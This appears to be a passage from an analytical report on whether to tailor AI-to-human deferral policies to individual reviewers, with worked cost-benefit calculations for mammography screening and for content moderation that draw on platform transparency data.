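Suppose a screening service lets an AI clear the exams it is confident about, flag the most suspicious, and leave the rest to radiologists. The service already has a deferral policy fitted to the average reviewer and is deciding whether to fit a separate one to each radiologist. Most of the figures for the calculation come from the studies above, and the table marks the assumptions.

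| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exams per radiologist a year | 4,700, with 29 cancers | Calculated from Eisemann and colleagues |
| Exams the AI leaves to the radiologist | 42% | Eisemann and colleagues |
| Cancers in those exams | 12 a year | Assumes the usual cancer rate, as Leibig and colleagues found for referred exams |
| Range of sensitivity, middle half of radiologists | 15.3 points | Assumes the same spread as for chest X-rays in Yu and colleagues |
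| Chance that a second reader finds a cancer the first missed | 87.2% | Leibig and colleagues, assuming independent errors |
| Answers needed to fit a policy | 392 archive exams, half with cancer | Assumption |
| Reading time for those | 7 hours | 67 seconds an exam, from Eisemann and colleagues |

The service needs to convert those seven hours into cancers found, and double reading gives a rough rate. At about 50 seconds an exam, a second reading of 1,000 exams takes 14 hours. If one reader finds 87.2% of the cancers that two find, the second reader adds about 0.8 cancers, or one for every 18 hours of reading. At that rate, the seven hours spent fitting a policy could instead find about 0.4 cancers through second readings.

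If sensitivities follow a bell curve, a 15.3-point range for the middle half means that radiologists differ from the group's mean by about 9 points on average. The gain is at most half of that, or 4.5 points. For a radiologist who reads 12 cancers a year, that is at most 0.54 additional cancers found per year. A second reader would already have found most of those, which leaves 0.07.

| | Two readers per exam | One reader per exam |
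|---|---|---|
| Most additional cancers found, per radiologist a year | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Fitting cost, in cancers | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Time to recover it, with no mismatch | 6 years | 9 months |
| Time to detect a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 80% | About 2 years | 4 to 5 years |

The last row assumes the service relies on routine exams. It needs about 22 verified cancers to detect such a fall, which takes nearly two years at 12 a year. With one reader, it must also wait two to three years for missed cancers to appear. If a mismatch loses as many cancers as a good match gains, tailoring increases the number detected only if the policy is mismatched less than half the time. A radiologist's skill would then have to stay much the same for at least four years with two readers, or eight to ten with one.

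For a service with two readers, the example favours the average-reviewer policy. With tailoring, a site with ten radiologists would find at most one more cancer every 17 months, in addition to the roughly 145 it already finds each year. The result depends partly on how many hours finding a cancer is considered worth. If it is worth 100 hours, the time spent on fitting would be recovered in about a year instead of six. The second reader may also be less reliable on exams that are hard for the AI. If that reader found only 70% of the cancers in those exams, tailoring could add at most 0.16 cancers a year per radiologist. Both changes strengthen the case for tailoring, but the gain is still an upper limit that a real policy would not reach. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which the service would have to count before making a change.

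A service with one reader per exam has more to gain from tailoring, but it takes longer to notice from routine data that a policy no longer fits. Regular test sets could cut that delay to months. A single-reader service could reasonably run a small trial of an adaptive policy if it already uses such tests, knows who is reading, and falls back to the average-reviewer policy for anyone new.

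## Content moderation

Online platforms have plenty of cases to learn a moderator's strengths from. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to the trade news site Social Media Today, which cites the company's EU filing. That leaves about 34,000 removals a day that involved human review. A platform can therefore collect in days as many answers as a screening service would collect in years. But the answers are harder to interpret, because the correct decision on a post depends on a written policy that the platform can change at any time.

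### How a post reaches a moderator

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online services to publish moderation data at least once a year, and the largest platforms to do so twice a year, as the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) covers the first half of 2025 and describes the moderation process in detail.

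Rate limits stop accounts that act too fast to be human. Matching software compares new posts with known violations and usually removes copies. AI models estimate how likely other posts are to break a rule, then remove them, show them to fewer people or do nothing. The models also pick posts for human review, giving priority to likely or severe violations and to posts that are spreading fast. Moderators review these posts and reports from users.

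When a post requires language skills, Meta sends it to a team that reads the language. It sends nudity and similar content to a global pool of about 4,600 moderators. Many moderators also specialise in a policy area or region. Users can appeal if Meta removes their post or rejects their report, and may then be able to take the dispute to an outside body.

| Facebook, EU, January to June 2025 | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals against removal | Posts restored, per 100 appeals |
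|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10,943,611 | 99.4% | 389,031 | 27 |
| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 147,042 | 68% | 20,069 | 27 |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 197,216 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,355,744 | 15% | 312,166 | 17 |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 120,055 | 16 |
| All removals | 23,800,120 | 81% | 2,253,559 | 35 |

Spam removals outnumber removals for violence and incitement by 16 to 1, but the removals that weren't automatic include about 607,000 for violence and incitement and only about 62,000 for spam. Coverage can't be calculated from these counts because they leave out the posts that the AI or a moderator decided to keep.

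Meta says it routes posts based on the AI's estimate, the post's severity and reach, and the review team's language or speciality. It doesn't mention the individual moderator's skill. This routing is a confidence-based deferral policy with some tailoring to teams.

*Trading nuance for scale*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions on eight large platforms, found that the platforms made most of them automatically and applied them uniformly across Europe, although the records lack data on language. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared these records with the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but marked none of their individual decisions as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its decisions as manual, which the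 researchers consider implausible because X made most of them on the day the post appeared. Operators should therefore treat published automation shares as approximate.

### What the published error rates measure

Trujillo and colleagues also collected the platforms' figures for their automated systems. Precision is the share of a system's removals that were correct, and recall is the share of all violations it caught.

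| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100.0% | 96.0% | 52.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 97.0% | 73.0% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| Snapchat | 84.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| YouTube, user posts | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's system can be almost perfectly accurate and still miss nearly half of all violations, because violations are rare, just as cancers are rare among people who are screened. YouTube's two recall figures differ so much that they probably don't measure the same thing.

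Error rates also depend on the denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people post on Facebook and Instagram, which could still mean up to 100 million mistakes per 100 billion posts. It also describes a bug in late 2025 that briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. A deferral policy fitted before such a bug would overestimate the AI's accuracy while the bug lasted, whoever the moderator was.

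These figures don't give the accuracy of individual moderators, or of the average moderator on borderline posts, so an operator has to measure both internally. Appeals provide a skewed sample of correct answers. On Facebook, 35 posts were restored for every 100 appeals. Across all platforms, users contested 165 million decisions and won 30% of the time, according to the journalist Stieffatre. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives the period as two years.

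Outside bodies reverse decisions more often. Stieffatre reports that they overturned 52% of the platform decisions they examined in the first half of 2025. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned the platform's decision in over 75% of the cases it decided between November 2024 and August 2025, though it ruled against the platform in some of these because the platform hadn't supplied the content (*Transparency Report*, 2025). People tend to appeal when they think they can win, so none of these rates estimates how often moderators are wrong.

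Appeals by authors also don't reveal harmful posts that a moderator left up. Platforms learn of those mainly when a user complains about a rejected report. Facebook received 1.94 million such complaints about ordinary posts in six months and removed content in about 10% of cases. A policy fitted only to authors' appeals would favour moderators who rarely remove anything.

Appeals may become more informative. The European Commission found in 2025 that Facebook and Instagram users couldn't explain why they were appealing. Meta has since made a binding commitment to add a text box and let users attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

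### Fewer moderators and better models

Platforms are reducing their moderation teams. Meta's number of EU moderators fell 23%, from about 7,700 to 5,900, in the roughly half a year between its two reports of 2026 (Social Media Today). TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in its August 2026 report, a drop of 41%. These are net changes, so if the platforms also hired moderators, more left than the totals suggest, although some may have moved to other work.

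Meta's Facebook report gives no figures for how long moderators stay or how many posts each one judges. TikTok's figures imply about nine human-reviewed removals per moderator per day, excluding posts that moderators reviewed and left up. An operator needs its own staff records to calculate the mismatch share, and should separate resignations from transfers between queues.

Outsourcing can make staffing changes more abrupt, because when a contract ends, a platform can lose a whole team at once, along with what it has learned about that team's skills. Meta has long paid firms such as Accenture to supply moderators, but in March 2026 it announced that it would rely less on these firms (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026). It said it would deploy newer AI systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods (quoted in Social Media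 Today, *Meta replaces moderation staff with AI, expands access to AI support bot*).

Meta has moved about half of its human review requests to large language models and plans to exceed 90% for some types of content, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. The company says its models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. One employee told the Financial Times that the models still remove harmless posts and get too little oversight. Other staff described "skeleton teams" after cuts of up to two-thirds, and said that the tools handle nuance poorly, especially outside English (*Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026)).

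Even if Meta's claim is right, there is still a case for tailoring. Suppose moderators' accuracy on borderline posts is normally distributed, with a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. An AI that makes 13% fewer errors than the average moderator is right on 91.3% of those posts, so about 40% of moderators are still more accurate, and tailoring raises accuracy by 1.4 points. If the AI instead made half as many errors as the average moderator, it would be right on 95%, and the gain would shrink to 0.4 points. Platform-wide averages don't show which figure applies to a particular language or topic.

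Meta trains these models on its reviewers' past decisions, so the models may repeat the reviewers' common mistakes or apply rules that have since changed. Testing such a model against more decisions from the same reviewers would overstate its accuracy.

### When the moderator and the label disagree

The reference label for a post is another person's reading of the platform's rules, so it can't show that a moderator was wrong the way a biopsy can show that a radiologist was. A moderator whose decision differs from the label may have made a mistake, followed an older version of the rule, or reached a different but reasonable conclusion.

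Moderation rules change. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon and Antifa when it appears together with signs of a threat. A moderator who removes this content when it shows no signs of a threat may be correctly applying an earlier rule. The label may also be outdated, if it predates the change.

Reviewers can start to label the same content differently even under an unchanged rule. In late 2025, Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that contained adult nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and new workflows, which changed how reviewers labelled the samples. An operator who scored a moderator's old decisions against the new labels would count some of this change as the moderator's error.

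Suppose a moderator disagrees with the label on 15 of 100 posts about threats, while the AI disagrees on 12. The AI appears better by 3 points, so a tailored policy would stop deferring these posts to the moderator. But 5 of the moderator's 15 disagreements are slips, 6 follow a superseded rule, and 4 are on posts on which policy specialists disagree. A briefing on the new rule would correct the 6, leaving the moderator right on 91 of the 96 posts with clear labels, or 95%. If the AI matched two of the unclear labels by chance, it is right on 86 of the 96, or 90%. The policy should therefore defer these posts to the moderator.

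Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response:

- **Mistakes** are differences in skill. If they persist on a fresh sample, the operator can tailor the policy to them.
- **Older rules** call for a briefing. A policy fitted to this gap would go out of date as soon as the moderator learned the new rule, and would meanwhile hide the need for training.
- **Reasonable disagreement** calls for a clearer rule or several opinions. Tailoring would send posts to whoever shares the labeller's view, which raises measured accuracy without necessarily improving decisions.

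To tell these apart, the operator can record which version of the rules applied to each decision and have two or three specialists independently label a sample. If most of a moderator's errors would have been correct under the old rule, the moderator probably missed the update. If the specialists disagree on a post, it shouldn't count towards anyone's score.

Random mistakes in the labels are less harmful than systematic ones. For a choice between removing and keeping a post, let $p$ be a moderator's true accuracy and $\eta$ the chance that the label is wrong, independently of the moderator. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

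$$p(1-\eta)+(1-p)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,p.$$

With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 10 points between a moderator and the AI shows up as 8. The gain from tailoring and the loss from a mismatch shrink by the same factor, so the break-even mismatch share stays the same apart from fitting costs. The operator needs about 1.6 times as many answers to detect the gap. These results don't hold if the labellers share an outdated rule or a point of view with some moderators, because the labels then favour those moderators.

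*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) offers one way to handle a policy that is unclear or changing. It models each person who labelled a dataset. The operator chooses the make-up of a jury, for example how many seats go to people with particular characteristics. The system draws many juries that fit this description, predicts how each member would judge the post, and combines the results into a verdict. Like a reviewer-specific policy, this method models individuals, but the operator decides openly whose views count, whereas rewarding a policy for agreement with a single label settles this without anyone having discussed it.

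*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) used content moderation to study a different arrangement, in which people set the conditions under which a model may decide. Explicit conditions are useful when rules change, because an operator can send all posts about a new rule to people on the day it takes effect, whereas a learned deferral policy first needs new answers from reviewers.

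Those answers may arrive slowly, even on a platform with millions of posts. Lykouris and Weng (2024) point out that human reviews also teach the algorithm, and that congestion in the review queue delays this feedback. Standard learning to defer assumes immediate feedback. A rule change can fill the queue with uncertain posts, so new labels may take longest to arrive when the old ones are least reliable.

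### Language teams and individual moderators

Tailoring the deferral policy to each team avoids many of these difficulties. A platform knows which team handles a post, and one departure barely changes the average skill of a large team.

Meta's figures suggest that languages differ enough to deserve separate treatment. The overturn rate in the table is the share of automatic actions on Facebook posts that Meta later reversed. The moderator counts cover Facebook and Instagram together.

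| Language | Moderators | Automation overturn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 3,045 | 20.6% |
| German | 635 | 18.5% |
| French | 606 | 15.7% |
| Italian | 343 | 23.1% |
| English | 310 | 10.7% |
| Polish | 135 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 16.2% |
| Estonian | 3 | 6.4% |
| Maltese | 1 | 24.7% |

Meta cautions that not every reversal corrects an error and that some errors are never reversed. Users may also appeal more often in some languages than in others. Still, if the AI really makes twice as many mistakes in Italian as in English, an operator should adjust the deferral threshold for each language before measuring any individual reviewer. Maltese has only one moderator, so the team policy and the reviewer-specific policy are the same, and the operator needs a plan for when that person is on holiday.

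Few platforms publish data that would allow such comparisons. Platforms using the DSA templates are supposed to report accuracy in all 24 official EU languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did. LinkedIn covered 22 languages and X covered 7. Snapchat reported by country instead, explaining that it doesn't generally track the language of posts. A platform has to detect a post's language or dialect reliably before it can route posts by team.

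*Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (2022) simulated 40 moderators judging offensive language. Ten had experience mainly with African American English (AAE), and the other 30 were 30 points less accurate on AAE posts. The system started with some information about which moderators suited which posts, and had to find the accurate moderators this information missed. For each post, it drew five moderators and followed the majority. When the initial information covered more moderators, it was more likely to include accurate ones for both AAE and non-AAE posts, and the learned policy was less biased.

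Suppose the AAE specialists are right on 90% of AAE posts, the other reviewers are right on 60%, and their errors are independent. The majority vote of five people drawn at random from the whole pool would be right 80% of the time, compared with 99% for five specialists. Identifying individual specialists would not improve accuracy further, because all ten are equally good.

More generally, let $p_t(x)$ be the average accuracy of team $t$ on post $x$, and keep $a$, $p_e$ and $\bar p$ for the AI, the individual and the whole pool. The gain from tailoring splits into two parts:

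$$G=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a,p_t)-\max(a,\bar p)\big]}_{\text{from knowing the team}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(a,p_e)-\max(a,p_t)\big]}_{\text{from also knowing the individual}}$$

An operator should estimate the gain from a deferral policy shared by the whole team before tailoring one to a single reviewer. Tailoring adds nothing where every reviewer outperforms the AI or none does.

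Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, modelled each moderator's expertise and biases. Their system trains a classifier and a deferral policy together, and sends posts the classifier is unsure about to one or more people. It was more accurate and fairer than the methods they compared it with, both with simulated moderators and with labels collected from crowd workers. Part of that improvement comes from choosing which people to ask. The hate-speech test by Mou and colleagues used only one reviewer, but its accuracy curves were invented.

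A mismatch can also arise when the reviewing team changes. Meta says it can quickly redeploy moderators when demand surges in one country, and can temporarily rely on its global teams. During a crisis, moderators with less local knowledge may therefore judge posts that the system routed for local specialists. The deferral policy should use the record of the team on duty, or the pool average if that team has no record on the topic.

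### A break-even example for two queues

Suppose a platform is considering a separate deferral policy for each moderator in its spam and threat queues. Moderators work fixed hours, so tailoring changes which posts they see but not how many. Each queue contains two equally common types of borderline post, such as open and coded threats, and moderators have time to review half of these posts. Under the average-reviewer policy, every moderator gets a random, even mix of the two types. Under a tailored policy, each moderator gets the type they judge better, and the AI handles the other.

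We assume that the AI and the average moderator are each equally accurate on both types of post. Individual moderators' accuracy on each type has a standard deviation of 5 points and is independent of their accuracy on the other. Giving each moderator the type they are better at then raises accuracy on the posts they review by $5/\sqrt{\pi}$, or 2.8 points, on average.

If a random colleague takes over, the old policy is as likely to send them the type they handle better as the type they handle worse, so the average loss is zero. The operator can accept that average for spam. A single mistake can matter far more with threats, so for those we use the average loss in the worst tenth of handovers, which is 6.2 points.

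The platform also has to check the moderators' answers. Meta already audits random samples of its reviewers' decisions, and such audits are enough here because every moderator sees both types under the existing policy. Suppose the auditors would otherwise handle appeals. Each spam appeal has about a 27% chance of correcting a mistake, so 392 audits would mean 107 fewer corrections. Threats are harder to label, so three auditors check each post, and those 1,176 audits would mean 190 fewer corrections.

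| | Spam | Threats | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removals in six months | 10,943,611 | 682,851 | Meta; threats are "violence and incitement" |
| Of these, not automatic | 62,102 | 606,854 | Calculated from Meta |
| Audits per moderator | 392 | 1,176 | Assumption |
| Corrections per appeal | 27.2% | 16.2% | Meta, counting every restored post as a correction |
| Fitting cost, in errors | 107 | 190 | Calculated |
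| Gain per post while matched | 2.8 points | 2.8 points | Assumption about skill |
| Loss per post while mismatched | 0 | 6.2 points | Average handover; worst tenth |
| Mismatch share | 12% | 12% | Half of Meta's 23% fall in staff |
| Reviewed posts needed to break even | 4,300 | 10,800 | Calculated |

The mismatch share is based on the assumptions that departures are spread evenly over the half-year and that the platform keeps using a departed moderator's policy until the next refit. Under these assumptions, the policy is out of date for half the period on average.

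At 200 posts a day per moderator, also an assumption, tailoring breaks even after 22 working days for spam and 54 for threats. Three full-time moderators could handle all the non-automatic spam removals. Over six months, tailoring would prevent about 1,200 errors after accounting for fitting, or one for every 9,000 spam removals. For threats, 24 full-time moderators would be enough, and tailoring would prevent about 6,100 errors, or one for every 110 removals. Both totals leave out posts that moderators reviewed and kept, so the real queues are larger.

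The result for threats depends on having only a few moderators share the queue. If 500 moderators shared it, each would review only about 1,200 posts in six months, far below the 10,800 needed, and fitting 500 separate policies would lose about 84,500 more corrections than it gained. If the platform instead fitted one policy to each of 20 language or topic teams, and this captured a third of the individual gain with no mismatch, it would still reduce errors by about 1,900 overall.

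Label ambiguity further weakens the case for individual policies. If half of the variance between moderators on threats came from unclear rules, the break-even point would rise from 10,800 posts to about 15,300. A rule change would also force the platform to repeat the audits, even if no moderators had left.

The platform can run the new policy silently before letting it change any live decisions. Meta tests new automation this way, logging what the system would have done and asking human reviewers to assess it. In the threats queue, reviewers should separately check the dangerous posts that the new policy would have left up, because a small rise in those could outweigh a larger fall in wrongful removals.
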